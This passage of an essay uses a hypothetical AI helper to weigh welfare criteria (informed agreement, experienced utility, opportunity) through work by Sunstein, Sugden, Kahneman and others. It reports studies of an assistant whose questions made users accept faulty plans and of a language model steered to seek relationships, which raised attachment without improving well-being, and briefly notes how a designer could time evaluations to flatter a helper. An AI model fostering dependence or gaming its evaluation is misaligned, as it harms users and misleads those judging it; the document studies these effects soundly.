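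Sunstein's harder case is Mary, who is enrolled in a Bronze health plan by default. The plan is cheap, but it covers less than the others and leaves her to pay more of her own bills before the insurance starts. Mary is happy with it and wouldn't change plans if someone offered. Sunstein then imagines a second world where she starts in the Gold plan, which is dearer but more generous, and there she is just as happy to stay with Gold. Whoever sets the default can truthfully say that Mary thinks it suits her, whichever of the two plans they choose.

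Sunstein accepts this. He thinks the only way to choose between the two worlds is to look into Mary's welfare directly, or perhaps to find out what informed people select when they have to make an active choice. He argues that the criterion still limits whoever sets the default, because it rules out any plan Mary would dislike once she had it.

Sugden thinks this both concedes too much and claims too much. He uses Sunstein's example of Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. Thomas decides to have it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and decides against it if she stresses what he could lose by going ahead. His judgement of what is better for him depends on the context, so it can't determine which context he should choose in. His judgement also doesn't become stable once he has decided. Sugden imagines Thomas agreeing to the operation, then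 reading a medical website shortly beforehand that stresses what he could lose by having it, and wishing he had refused.

Dana's helper has the same problem with the time of day. If it asks her in the morning, she chooses the piano, and she tells an interviewer who calls the next morning that she approves. She might tell an interviewer who calls in the evening that she'd rather have watched the series. If she had all the facts both times, more information won't make her answers agree. The score for informed agreement therefore depends partly on when the interviewer calls, and a designer who wants asking to score well can have the helper and the interviewer call at the same hour.

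A stricter definition doesn't solve this. If a plan passes when Mary endorses it once she has it, both Bronze and Gold pass. If it passes only when she would endorse it under every default, neither does, and the helper has no acceptable plan. To choose between Bronze and Gold, Sunstein has to bring in some other view of welfare, and the choice then depends on that view rather than on Mary's endorsement. Sugden instead judges by people's opportunities.

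Informed agreement still gives a definite answer for people like Luke and Ted, whose judgement is the same before and after, and asking is an excellent way to find it. For Mary, it can still exclude options. If she would dislike the Silver plan whichever plan she started in, the helper can rule it out without choosing between the others. Asking Dana at several times of day can also exclude options, and is better than asking once because it shows which of her answers stay the same.

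Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, draws a more drastic conclusion from the exchange. If people end up equally content whichever way they are nudged, perhaps because they adjust their opinions to fit what they have, their approval is at most evidence that they are better off. He would justify nudges by rules of thumb about what is good for most people, such as that fruit is a healthier dessert than chocolate mousse. This is sensible for a cafeteria, but it moves the decision from the eater to whoever picks the rules. It also helps Dana little, because there is no comparable rule for whether a tired person with a lesson on Thursday should practise.

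### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, dispute an obvious answer to Sugden, which is that at least one of Mary's judgements must be a mistake and that without the mistakes she would have a single opinion. They argue that this answer assumes a strange picture of a person, in which a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences is trapped in a psychological shell that keeps it from getting what it wants. Economists who rely on this picture describe the psychology of the shell in detail, but don't explain how the agent inside thinks or why its preferences should be consistent.

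One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who received the mug first and could then sell it back, valued it at a median of $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is hardly a reason to value it at more than twice as much, so something seems to have gone wrong, but it's hard to say whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another study, office workers picked a free snack for a day the following week, and they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier. They already knew what apples and Mars bars taste like and that they would get hungry, so giving them more information wouldn't reveal which snack they really wanted.

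Infante and colleagues do accept that people can make clear mistakes. Customers who pay more than they need to for the same electricity, because the tariffs are confusing, would presumably rather pay less. Price ranks those tariffs in an order that doesn't depend on how the customer sees them, whereas there is no such order for apples and Mars bars, or for Dana's evenings.

Fumagalli replies that informed preference theories don't need the inner agent. They set conditions on preferences, such as accurate information and freedom from cycles, and one can check whether a preference meets them without a theory of the mind that produced it. Bernheim and Rangel's method, for example, works from choices and doesn't assume that a complete ranking underlies them. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends a similar position by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns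 how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. He argues that only the procedural version leads to an inner agent.

Fumagalli also thinks critics exaggerate how much disagreement is left once the conditions are in place. When someone's valuation varies with the context, an economist can often put limits on it. Suppose someone values the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as an owner. A price of $2 is a good deal for her and a price of $10 is a bad one. Only prices between $3.12 and $7.12 are in doubt.

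This answers the objection about psychology. Hausman once disputed the charge that Thaler and Sunstein's position requires an inner agent and now agrees with it, but Fumagalli's version of the theory doesn't depend on theirs. The objection about missing answers is harder to meet. The theory doesn't determine whether buying the mug at $5 makes Dana better off, or whether the piano or the series is better for her if her considered answer changes between morning and evening. Fumagalli argues that people tend to do better by satisfying consistent preferences. This is convincing for the stamp collector in the money pump, but less so for Dana, who could become consistent by always choosing the piano or by always choosing the series. Deciding which is better would require a measure of how well her evenings go, and the dispute is about which measure to use.

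Even the strongest version of the case for asking therefore supports a weaker conclusion than it first seemed to. Informed agreement can rule out plans that Dana rejects once she knows the facts, and often only one will be left. Where several are left, asking her again lets her make the final decision, which may be reason enough to ask, but her answer doesn't show that the plan she picked was better than the others.

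### Agreeing to a faulty plan

All of this assumes that Dana has the relevant facts when she agrees. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the questions themselves can make people less likely to check. In its experiment, 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a dinner. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it answered, and answered the other half straight away.

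Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement that was on the screen the whole time. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it, and then recommend a self-install lock that matched the user's reply but would take two weeks to arrive.

People liked the assistant more when it asked them questions. On seven-point scales, their average satisfaction was 5.3 with questions and 4.9 without, and their rating of how well it understood their requirements and preferences was 5.4 with questions and 4.9 without. Both differences are about a third of a standard deviation. People who answered questions also spent less time reading the result, 55 seconds on average compared with 81, and felt less need to double-check it.

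They also accepted more of the answers unchanged, 60% compared with 46%, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. Acceptance rose from 39% to 52% for faulty answers and by about as much for correct ones, from 61% to 76%, so the increase was not just due to worse judgement. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept answers in general. Some of the increase was justified, because the answers now fitted people's preferences better and fewer people requested changes on grounds of taste.

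Applied to 300 answers, of which 100 are correct and 200 faulty as in the experiment, these rates give:

| Result | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, correct | 61 | 76 |
| Accepted, faulty | 78 | 104 |
| Sent back | 161 | 120 |

Acceptances rose from 139 to 180 with asking, but 26 of the 41 extra acceptances were for plans that break a requirement, so the increase alone doesn't show that asking works. Most people who accepted a faulty part hadn't identified the fault, so their agreement, though real, wasn't informed. Among those who later said they had noticed the fault, 24% had left that part of the plan alone, compared with 92% of those who said they hadn't.

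Judged by informed agreement, asking could even do worse than not asking. Suppose the assistant fixes every answer people send back, and nobody would knowingly keep a faulty plan. People who weren't asked anything would end up with 222 plans out of 300 that they could endorse on the facts (74%), compared with 196 (65%) for people who were asked. Both assumptions are too generous, and the experiment kept the number of faults the same in both groups, whereas a real assistant that asks good questions might make fewer. Faults would also usually be rarer than in the experiment. If one answer in ten were faulty and people responded at the same rates, the gap would shrink to about one percentage point, and the questions would prevent a lot of needless revision. Whether asking fails by its own criterion depends on how often the helper is wrong and how much harm a missed fault does.

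The risk seems greatest in the parts of a plan that the assistant asks about. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty plan when the fault was in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They were also less likely to point out the fault when it was in a part they had discussed (23% against 37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make people feel that part of the task is settled, or that a plan shaped by their own preference may look more carefully considered than it is. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

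The size of the effect is uncertain. Nobody had to live with the plans, and the faults were all of one kind. The questions had no statistically significant effect on how often people reported a fault (30% with questions, 38% without) or later said they had noticed it (40% and 50%). For the faulty part of each plan alone, the difference in acceptance was smaller (66% against 57%) and no longer significant.

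A helper can reduce the risk by checking its plans most carefully where it has just asked a question. If Dana says she would like to work on the difficult piece, the helper should make sure she has the sheet music before suggesting that she spend the evening on it. The person who scores the helper also has to tell Dana about any fault before asking whether she endorses the plan. Zheng and colleagues explained each planted fault at the end of their study, but they asked people only whether they had noticed it, not whether they still wanted the plan.

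## The case for tracking enjoyment, judged by satisfaction

Asking Dana what she wants narrowed her options for the evening to the piano or the series, but her answer changes between morning and evening, so asking again won't settle which to choose. Whichever plan she follows, the evening will feel good or bad to her as it happens. A helper can collect evidence of how it feels without deciding which of her answers to believe.

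### Utility as weight and utility as feeling

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which economists infer from behavior. Experienced utility is pleasure or pain, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in the eighteenth century. The paper gives the example of a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility, but the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

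People with normal memories can make similar mistakes, because they choose by what they remember. Kahneman and his coauthors therefore distinguish instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels, from remembered utility, which is the person's later judgement of the whole episode. In one experiment they describe, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30, while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 69% chose the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Of the 21 people whose pain clearly eased in the last half-minute, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

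This fits a pattern called peak-end evaluation. People's later judgment of an episode is close to the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end, and its length hardly matters. Among colonoscopy patients, that average had a correlation of 0.67 with how bad they later judged the procedure to be. The procedure's length had a correlation of 0.03 with the same judgment, even though some procedures were much longer than others.

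Most people in the cold-water experiment knew which trial had been longer. When people compare two such trials on paper, they almost always choose the one with less pain. So if a helper had shown them the record first, they would probably have given informed agreement to the short trial. Even someone who cares only about informed agreement therefore has a reason to collect momentary ratings, since a person who relies on memory lacks some of the facts about her own evenings.

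Another advantage of ratings is that they measure experienced utility, which doesn't depend on what people choose, as Mitrouchev (2023) notes in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*. A helper can therefore use them to judge Dana's choices. Her choices run in a circle, but if each evening gets a number for how it felt, the numbers will put the evenings in a consistent order. The helper also doesn't have to side with the morning Dana or the evening Dana, because if the piano feels worse when she is tired, her ratings on tired evenings will be lower.

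### Adding up an evening

To judge a whole evening, the helper has to combine the ratings somehow. Kahneman and colleagues add them. If u(t) is how Dana feels at time t, on a scale where 0 is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, the total utility of an evening of T hours is

U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt,

which, if her feelings are steady within each hour, is just the sum of the hourly ratings. Suppose Dana gives the ratings below, and that after an hour on the phone she goes to bed, with sleep counting as 0.

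| Plan | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Total | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Piano | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Phone call | 4 | asleep | asleep | 4 | 4 |

The series has the highest total and the call has the lowest. From memory, she might well rank them in the reverse order, because the call was short but good throughout. This is a guess, since the experiments used short episodes that people only had to sit through.

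Adding the ratings assumes, among other things, that zero is neutral. If Dana feels neutral at what she calls 1.5, the totals become 1.5 for the series, 0.5 for the piano and 2.5 for the call, so the call moves from last place to first. Plain addition also requires equal steps on the scale, so that an hour at 4 is worth two hours at 2. Kahneman and colleagues prove a second theorem for scales that give only the order of feelings and a neutral point. This theorem still allows adding, but someone must first convert each rating into a value, for instance by judging whether one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3.

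Separability is the assumption that making one part of an evening feel better improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it. It concerns feelings, not activities, so the order of activities can still matter. In Mitrouchev's example, John rates a football game 6 and a beer afterwards 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, he rates it only 5 and the game −3, because he plays on a full stomach, for a total of 2. The theory handles this example correctly, because the lower total reflects how the new order changed both feelings. Mitrouchev still doubts the assumption for episodes that are close together. Because an activity's feel depends on what surrounds it, a helper can't rate "piano" once and reuse the number for every kind of evening.

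Time neutrality is the assumption that an hour counts the same whenever it happens. Dana's piano evening is worth 5 whether the best hour comes first or last, unless the order changes how the hours feel. Mitrouchev imagines a worker who gives less weight to the misery of getting up than to the pleasure of playing with his cat after work, because he cares more about the cat. Parfit thought people needed a reason for weighting time unequally. He imagined someone who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. That indifference is hard to defend, but wanting an evening to get better as it goes on is much less strange.

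Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, considers any rule for combining momentary ratings arbitrary unless objective principles support it. Kahneman and colleagues do state their principles, so anyone can see what they would have to accept to use the rule. But Dana's ratings can't show whether she should accept those principles, because the principles determine how to combine the ratings.

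### How much a win on satisfaction is worth

Tracking enjoyment should do well when the score is total enjoyment. A helper that asks Dana will do as well only if she can predict her feelings and wants the evening that feels best. Even her ability to predict her feelings is doubtful. Kahneman and colleagues cite experiments in which people couldn't predict how their taste for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change over a week of repetition.

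Using the same ratings to steer the helper and to score it would be circular. Fresh ratings fix that problem, but not an error that affects all her ratings. Bernheim points out that people may use the middle of a scale for whatever they have come to expect. Their report is then

h = m + (u − ū),

where m is the midpoint, u is how they feel and ū is how they expect to feel on average. If Dana does this, and her expectations are right, her ratings will average m during her month with each helper. The comparison will show no difference even if one helper made her much happier.

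Researchers often check one measure of happiness against another, such as self-reports against brain activity. Bernheim calls this circular too, since a correlation shows only that the measures have something in common. He is right that a correlation can't prove the common factor is well-being, but some explanations are more plausible than others. In the colonoscopy research, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute, and the peak-end average of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with what the patients said afterwards. The obvious explanation is that the observer could see when the patients were in pain. Similarly, Dana could carry a beeper that prompts her at random moments to record how she feels, and the helper wouldn't see her answers.

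Passing that test would show that the helper is good at producing enjoyable evenings, but not that a helper should aim for them. Kahneman and colleagues accept this limit and apply their theory only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant criterion.

### Liking and wanting

Most real helpers have data on return visits and time spent instead of momentary ratings. These data may show what psychologists call "wanting", the drive to seek or continue an experience, and not "liking", the pleasure of it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting a thing they like less and less, as in addiction.

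In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this split in people talking to AI. They ran two trials with 3,534 UK adults in total. In one, 2,028 people had conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

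Everyone talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that researchers can download and modify. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, a pattern they could add to or subtract from the model's internal activity, to control how much the model sought a relationship with the user. At one extreme it was cold and formal. At the other it joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had personal experiences and took a personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned people to one of five versions, and also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy and whether the model had access to earlier conversations.

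After each conversation in the four-week trial, people rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by about 0.17 points per session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions had risen by about 0.19, so the rise accounted for roughly half the change. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed.

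Attachment grew over the same month. The main measure was how sad people said they felt, in weekly reports, when the conversations ended. This sadness was 6 points higher on average with relationship-seeking models. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones. People who had used relationship-seeking models were also about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. They felt more understood by the model, on average, than people who had used the colder versions, but that feeling declined over the month.

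Kirk and colleagues measured psychosocial health with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being, and found no discernible benefit from the relationship-seeking models. The difference from the relationship-avoiding models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10), so a large benefit over four weeks is unlikely. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

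Kirk and colleagues also compared how each person's liking and wanting changed over time. The two rose or fell together for 63% of people, but for 23% wanting rose while liking fell. The researchers estimate that this second pattern occurs in one extra person for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

The sessions were scheduled, so these results don't show people freely returning to something they had stopped enjoying. Instead, the study measured wanting by sadness, stated intentions and whether people took extra time to say goodbye at the end. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Although 44% said goodbye, the rate wasn't significantly higher for relationship-seeking models overall. The same moderately warm version scored highest on both engagement and attachment, so a designer choosing by either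 measure would have picked it.

The relationship-seeking models were still ahead after a month if we judge them only by how the conversations felt. But a designer who judged by the first session would have expected a lead nearly three times as large, and one who judged by users' growing attachment might have thought the lead was increasing.

### When return visits mislead

Suppose Dana's helper adds an AI companion to her options for one evening a week. Over four weeks, her enjoyment of it falls from 3 to 2, then 1, then 0, while her chance of choosing to return rises from 60% to 90%. Her enjoyment of the piano stays at 2, and her chance of returning to it at 40%. A helper that chooses by return visits gives her the companion every week, for a total enjoyment of 6. The piano every week would give her 8. A helper that tracks her enjoyment could use the companion for two weeks and then switch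 to the piano, for a total of 9.

The helper that counts visits therefore comes last on satisfaction, even though its own measure improves every week. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Kirk and colleagues found in about a quarter of their participants.

Memory can cause the same failure without any craving. A helper that learned from the cold-water participants' choices about which trial to repeat would have given most of them the extra 30 seconds. In experiments with unpleasant noises, people likewise preferred to repeat a loud noise followed by a quieter one over the loud noise alone, and they continued to do so over ten decisions.

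Return visits are still some evidence of enjoyment. Liking and wanting moved together for most of Kirk's participants, and some studies find that people's choices largely agree with their reported well-being. But Dana's visits alone don't show whether she is one of the exceptions. Her helper should sometimes ask her during an evening how it feels, and give her answers more weight than whether she comes back. Even then, the helper could raise her ratings by changing what she enjoys, which is a separate problem.

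### Whether enjoyment can overrule Dana

Better measurement doesn't resolve Hausman's (2010) criticism of economists who propose that welfare economics should aim at happiness instead of preference satisfaction. He accepts that information about happiness is sometimes useful. But he thinks happiness can't replace preferences, because the idea is too ambiguous and the objections to equating it with welfare are too serious.

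Kahneman came to doubt that momentary happiness was what people wanted. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said that people want to be satisfied with their lives, and that they judge this by what they remember and the story they tell about themselves. On this view, someone who chose the longer cold-water trial may have been right to prefer the better memory. Likewise, the phone call could have given Dana a better evening than the series, despite its lower total enjoyment.

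A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain matter to how well off someone is, can include memories in the total. Kahneman and colleagues treat a safari and the later evenings of slides and stories as parts of one outcome. If Dana spends an hour that week thinking happily about the call, at a rating of 3, the call's total rises from 4 to 7 and passes that of the series. Memories then count to the extent that people enjoy having them. This resolves some of the ambiguity, but scoring an evening properly could then take weeks.

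The objection that enjoyment isn't all that matters is harder to answer. Bernheim imagines a pill that gives someone all the sensations of a two-week holiday and leaves them convinced it happened. He suspects that most people would still choose the real holiday, and he sees no good reason to overrule them. Suppose Dana, knowing all the facts, says both in the morning and in the evening that she would rather practise the piano than watch the series, because she wants to be someone who plays. If the series feels better, including afterwards, then judged by satisfaction, she is wrong about which evening is better for her. What she says counts only as evidence of how she feels.

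Dana's answers agree here, so this goes well beyond the original reason for turning to enjoyment, which was that her answers conflicted. That conflict might justify using her ratings to choose between plans when her considered answers don't settle the choice, but it doesn't justify ignoring those answers when they are clear. The position in *Utility and Happiness* would suit this smaller role. *Utility and Happiness* argues that felt happiness is systematically related to utility but isn't the same thing, so economists should neither ignore happiness nor treat it as the whole of utility.

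The hedonist can reply that Dana's claims about her own good are less reliable than they seem. The man with the toasters is sincerely indifferent between them, but the shock still hurts him. If being a pianist matters to Dana, her pride in it will raise her ratings, and any resentment at being overruled will lower them. In the holiday case, people may care about things besides their own welfare. Someone might want to have really seen a place even if it does them no good, much as a parent might give up a comfortable evening for a child.

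The toaster example is convincing because the man is missing a fact, whereas Dana isn't missing one and has a reason for her choice. The reply about the holiday is consistent, but if Dana's welfare is only how she feels, and she cares about more than that, then a helper that serves her welfare may not give her the help she wants.

Hedonists also don't have to let a helper overrule Dana. Kahneman and colleagues deny that their findings support paternalism. The findings weaken one argument against it, that people generally know what is good for them, but not others, such as the value of freedom and the danger that those with coercive power will abuse it. A hedonist could therefore think the series would be better for Dana and still want the helper to leave the choice to her. A hedonist can object to the danger of abuse in terms of pleasure and pain, but would need a different standard to value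 freedom for its own sake.

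## The case for deferring to choice, judged by opportunity

Being free to choose is good for Dana by the standard of opportunity, whether or not she would endorse or enjoy what she chooses. The standard's best-known defender is Sugden, the economist who argued with Sunstein about nudges. He proposed it in *The opportunity criterion* (2004) and developed it in a book, *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He claims that a person can reasonably want more options even if she has no stable preferences among them. If he is right, a helper can do Dana some good without deciding whether the piano is better than the series.

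### Wanting options before knowing which to take

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden imagines someone aged 30 choosing a pension plan. She doesn't know whether at 70 or 80 she will want to take a world cruise, pay for her own care, help her children buy homes or leave a large sum to stray dogs. She can still see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one, other things being equal. A financial adviser can tell her so without any view about what matters in her life, and it isn't the adviser's job to have one.

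Dana is in much the same position on Sunday when she thinks about Thursday. She can't predict what she will feel like doing, but she can want the piano, the series and the phone call all to be available. Her circular choices don't undermine this wish. If set A contains everything in B, and B contains everything in C, then A contains everything in C. A ranking of sets by what they contain therefore can't be circular, however Dana chooses among the options.

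Economists usually value options for a different reason. For someone with a utility function u, a set of options S is worth as much as the best thing in it:

value of S = the highest u(x) for any x in S.

Under the formula, an extra option improves the set only if it is better than every option already there. The formula can't be applied to Dana because she has no utility function over her evenings. On Sugden's account, the extra option is good for her because she might come to want it.

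One worry is that someone with circular preferences and plenty of options is easy to exploit, like the stamp collector who paid for every swap. Sugden's 2004 paper models an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers with incoherent preferences, and in equilibrium this economy satisfies his criterion. Competition is presumably a large part of the reason, since a trader who charges the collector ten cents a swap can lose her to one who charges nine. Someone who relies on a single helper doesn't have that protection.

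### The responsible person

Dana may disapprove on Sunday of what she will want on Thursday, so it isn't obvious why she should care about being free to do it. Sugden's answer depends on whether she identifies with her actions past, present and future, as a responsible agent in his sense does. Such an agent regards the preferences she will act on later as hers, even if she doesn't know what they will be or would like to have different ones. Sugden rejects the idea that the morning Dana and the evening Dana are like two people with separate interests. The idea of the responsible agent is central enough that he originally named the whole proposal after it, in *The responsibility criterion* (Sugden 2003).

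Sugden's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* answers the economist Christian Schubert, who had read him roughly as excusing impulsive choices. If Dana deliberates on Thursday, her preference will rest on reasons, and if she spends the week cultivating a love of the piano, it will reflect that too. On Sunday she is only leaving Thursday's decision to her later self. Sugden accepts that his ideal somewhat resembles Disraeli's maxim about never complaining and never explaining, and that he was perhaps wrong to present it so uncritically.

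Sugden also designed the criterion for public policy. He is a contractarian, meaning that he tries to show each citizen separately why an arrangement is in her interest, and doesn't judge from outside how well everyone's life is going. His theory doesn't cover decisions that involve nobody else, such as whether to keep a resolution to run every morning, and it probably doesn't cover Dana's piano practice either. Using his criterion to judge her helper therefore extends it. The extension seems natural because the helper's position is so similar to the pension adviser's, but Sugden's arguments about markets don't automatically apply to the helper.

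### Which sets of options the criterion ranks

Let O and O′ be two sets of options. O offers more opportunity than O′ if

- O contains everything in O′, and
- O also contains something else that the person might conceivably want to choose.

Sugden doesn't try to compare two menus when neither contains the other, and Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, considers this a serious weakness. Dana's three activities make seven non-empty menus, and therefore 21 pairs of menus. In 12 of the pairs, one menu contains the other. The remaining nine, such as {piano, series} and {piano, friend}, are unranked. With five activities, the criterion ranks at most 39% of the pairs, and with ten it ranks at most 11%.

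Some of the gaps in the ranking are odd. Suppose Dana would never do her tax return if she could practise the piano instead. An evening when she can only practise and one when she can only do her taxes still have no ranking, because neither set of options contains the other.

Dana's imaginary scores avoided such gaps because they were counts of options. Deferring left five options open and asking left two, but Sugden's criterion supports that ranking only if the five include the two. To rank every pair of menus by counting, we must assume that all options are worth the same and decide what counts as one option. A television gives Dana far more opportunity than a piano, a telephone and a shelf of books if every episode of a 200-episode series is an option, but less if the whole series is one option.

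Sugden has raised this problem himself. Some economists try to solve it by rating varied sets of options more highly, but Fumagalli argues that it is hard to measure variety without knowing what the person cares about. Dana might find two piano pieces very different and all television much the same. A measure that uses such facts relies on her preferences, which Sugden wanted to avoid. The condition that she "might conceivably want" an option is also a problem because, as Sugden conceded in earlier work, accounts of what people might want seem bound to rely on contestable ideas of normal or reasonable preferences.

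He accepts that nobody can measure opportunity directly, but maintains that economists can judge policies by it without listing everyone's options. The lack of a direct measure is less of a problem for a helper than it sounds, because tuning the piano, renewing a subscription and finding out when the friend is at home each add an option without removing any.

### When deferring wins and when it loses

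Suppose every helper starts with the same set of options, O. A helper that defers leaves Dana with all of O, while one that commits her to plan a leaves her with only {a}, which can't offer more opportunity because a is already in O. Deferring therefore never scores lower on opportunity than a helper that works with the same options. As with the other strategies, this result was certain in advance, so it is no evidence that deferring is best for her.

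Other ways of helping can easily tie with deferring to choice, though. If a helper waits until the evening, tells Dana the facts and lets her change her mind, she still has all of O. She also keeps all of O if the helper works out what she would enjoy and only recommends it. A helper shrinks her opportunity by settling the evening in advance, not by asking questions or studying ratings.

Deferring can also do worse on opportunity if the helpers don't start with the same options. Telling Dana "you decide" doesn't add any options. Suppose the piano is out of tune and the friend goes out at eight. A helper that defers by leaving Dana alone leaves her with only the series. Another helper, which tracks her enjoyment, notices that she rates phone calls highly, so it messages the friend in time to arrange one. Dana can then choose between the series and the call, so the helper that aimed to make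 her happy has given her more opportunity than the one that aimed to respect her choices.

It also matters whether an option counts if Dana doesn't know about it. Fumagalli, citing Bernheim, notes that the opportunities people have can differ from the ones they perceive. If only perceived options count, telling Dana that her friend is free gives her more opportunity, so a helper that asks may do well by this criterion because of the facts it supplies.

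Every menu also has an order, which can affect what Dana picks. In *Opportunity, not Welfare*, van Emmerick and Dold (2022) recommend Sugden's criterion for judging laws partly because preferences depend on context and there is no neutral way to give people information. The criterion doesn't require deciding which context shows what Dana really wants, because a list with the series at the top contains the same options as one with the piano at the top. But it also treats the two lists as equal when a streaming company has paid to be at the top.

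### People who want to bind themselves

Suppose that on Sunday Dana tells her helper to lock the television on Wednesday, because she expects to be tempted to watch it then. On Wednesday she tells the helper to unlock it. A helper that defers to her latest choice will do so, which makes the lock useless. If the helper refuses, she has fewer options that evening than she would have had without a lock. Even a lock that takes ten minutes to open removes the option of watching at eight o'clock if she asks at eight.

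Schubert's main objection to the opportunity criterion is that people often have good reason to want such constraints. Sugden's theory allows for self-command, in which Dana leaves the television off although she could turn it on, but gives no credit for self-constraint, in which she arranges not to have the choice. In his formal analysis, present opportunities to restrict one's future opportunities have zero value. He points out that markets don't reliably satisfy a desire for constraint either, since someone who buys a lock can also buy a way around it.

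Sugden doesn't think that people who want constraints are necessarily irresponsible, and he accepts that a contractarian must take their wishes into account. But he calls these cases exceptional, and complains that critics pay far more attention to them than to people who choose inconsistently and don't want to be stopped. Fumagalli replies that people often bind themselves. Sugden has said that he may have been too casual in doubting how common self-control problems are, and that the criterion may need amending for them.

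Fumagalli's related objection seems harder to answer. Deferring lets Dana's judgement when she acts override her judgement when she plans, and he sees no reason to prefer the former. Sugden can say that Dana delegated the decision to herself. But on Sunday she tried to do the opposite, and the fact that Wednesday comes later is not enough to show that Wednesday's instruction should prevail. Deferring is a reasonable policy for someone like Dana, who merely chooses differently at different hours, but for someone who has asked for a lock, it favours one of her conflicting judgements over the other.

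Schubert would replace simple opportunity with the opportunity to learn new preferences. Sugden responds by comparing a good supermarket with a niche shop that sells only esoteric products the shopper has never tried. The niche shop offers more chances to acquire new tastes, but few people would want to do all their weekly shopping there.

Another reason to want fewer options is that choosing can be exhausting. Schubert cites an experiment in which supermarket customers could taste either six jams or twenty-four, and those offered six were more likely to buy. Sugden replies that later research failed to replicate the result, and that Amazon and Wal-Mart have done extremely well by offering enormous ranges. Their success shows that big selections don't drive most shoppers away. But shoppers can ignore most of what a shop sells, whereas a helper that presents Dana with forty ideas every evening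 makes her read them.

### Using the options

Dold and Rizzo agree with Sugden that choice overload is probably not a severe problem in most shops. But in *The limits of opportunity-only* (2021), they object that people also care about their sense of agency, the feeling of being a competent author of one's own life, and that extra options can weaken it. Adding an item to a menu can change which of the old items people choose, for instance if it is there mainly to make another look good. Dold and Rizzo describe nested sets of options where a person who cares about agency might prefer the smallest set to the largest, contrary to Sugden's ranking. *Taking psychology seriously* draws on self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, to argue similarly that people need both options and the capability to use them.

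Sugden agrees that a sense of competence and autonomy matters to most people's well-being, but he treats it, like health, as one of the things people can weigh when they choose. Someone choosing between a well-paid job and a more challenging one can give her sense of agency as much weight as she likes. Opportunity is the menu from which she pursues whatever matters to her, so he sees no reason to include agency in the measure of opportunity. He also takes autonomy to be just a person's sense of being in control of what she does, and denies that acting on unstable preferences shows a lack of it.

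This works well when the person can see what is at stake in the choice, but less well when the new options change her without her choosing it. Sugden discusses a small town where a hypermarket opens. Residents might fear what it will do to their tastes but be unable to resist its low prices, or they might stay away and still pick up the new tastes from neighbours who shop there. He concedes that his book has little to say about the temptation to shop there and doesn't consider how tastes spread between neighbours.

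Sugden's opportunity standard can accommodate some of the point about skills. A beginner who has a piano can practise but can't yet play a Chopin nocturne. Lessons would give her that option, so a helper that teaches Dana a skill like this widens her choices by Sugden's standard. But if a skill only helps her choose more wisely among things she can already do, teaching it doesn't count in the helper's favour.

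### Whether to give up ranking the options themselves

Sugden's proposal is radical because it doesn't try to say which evening is better for Dana and ranks only menus. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that Sugden's criticism of other economists doesn't justify going so far. She accepts much of his case against the inner rational agent, but thinks an economist can look to what a person wants from her options, which is more basic than her preferences. Dana wants her evenings to be worthwhile, restful and sociable. She weighs these desires only when she has to choose, and these desires may be too vague to determine the weights.

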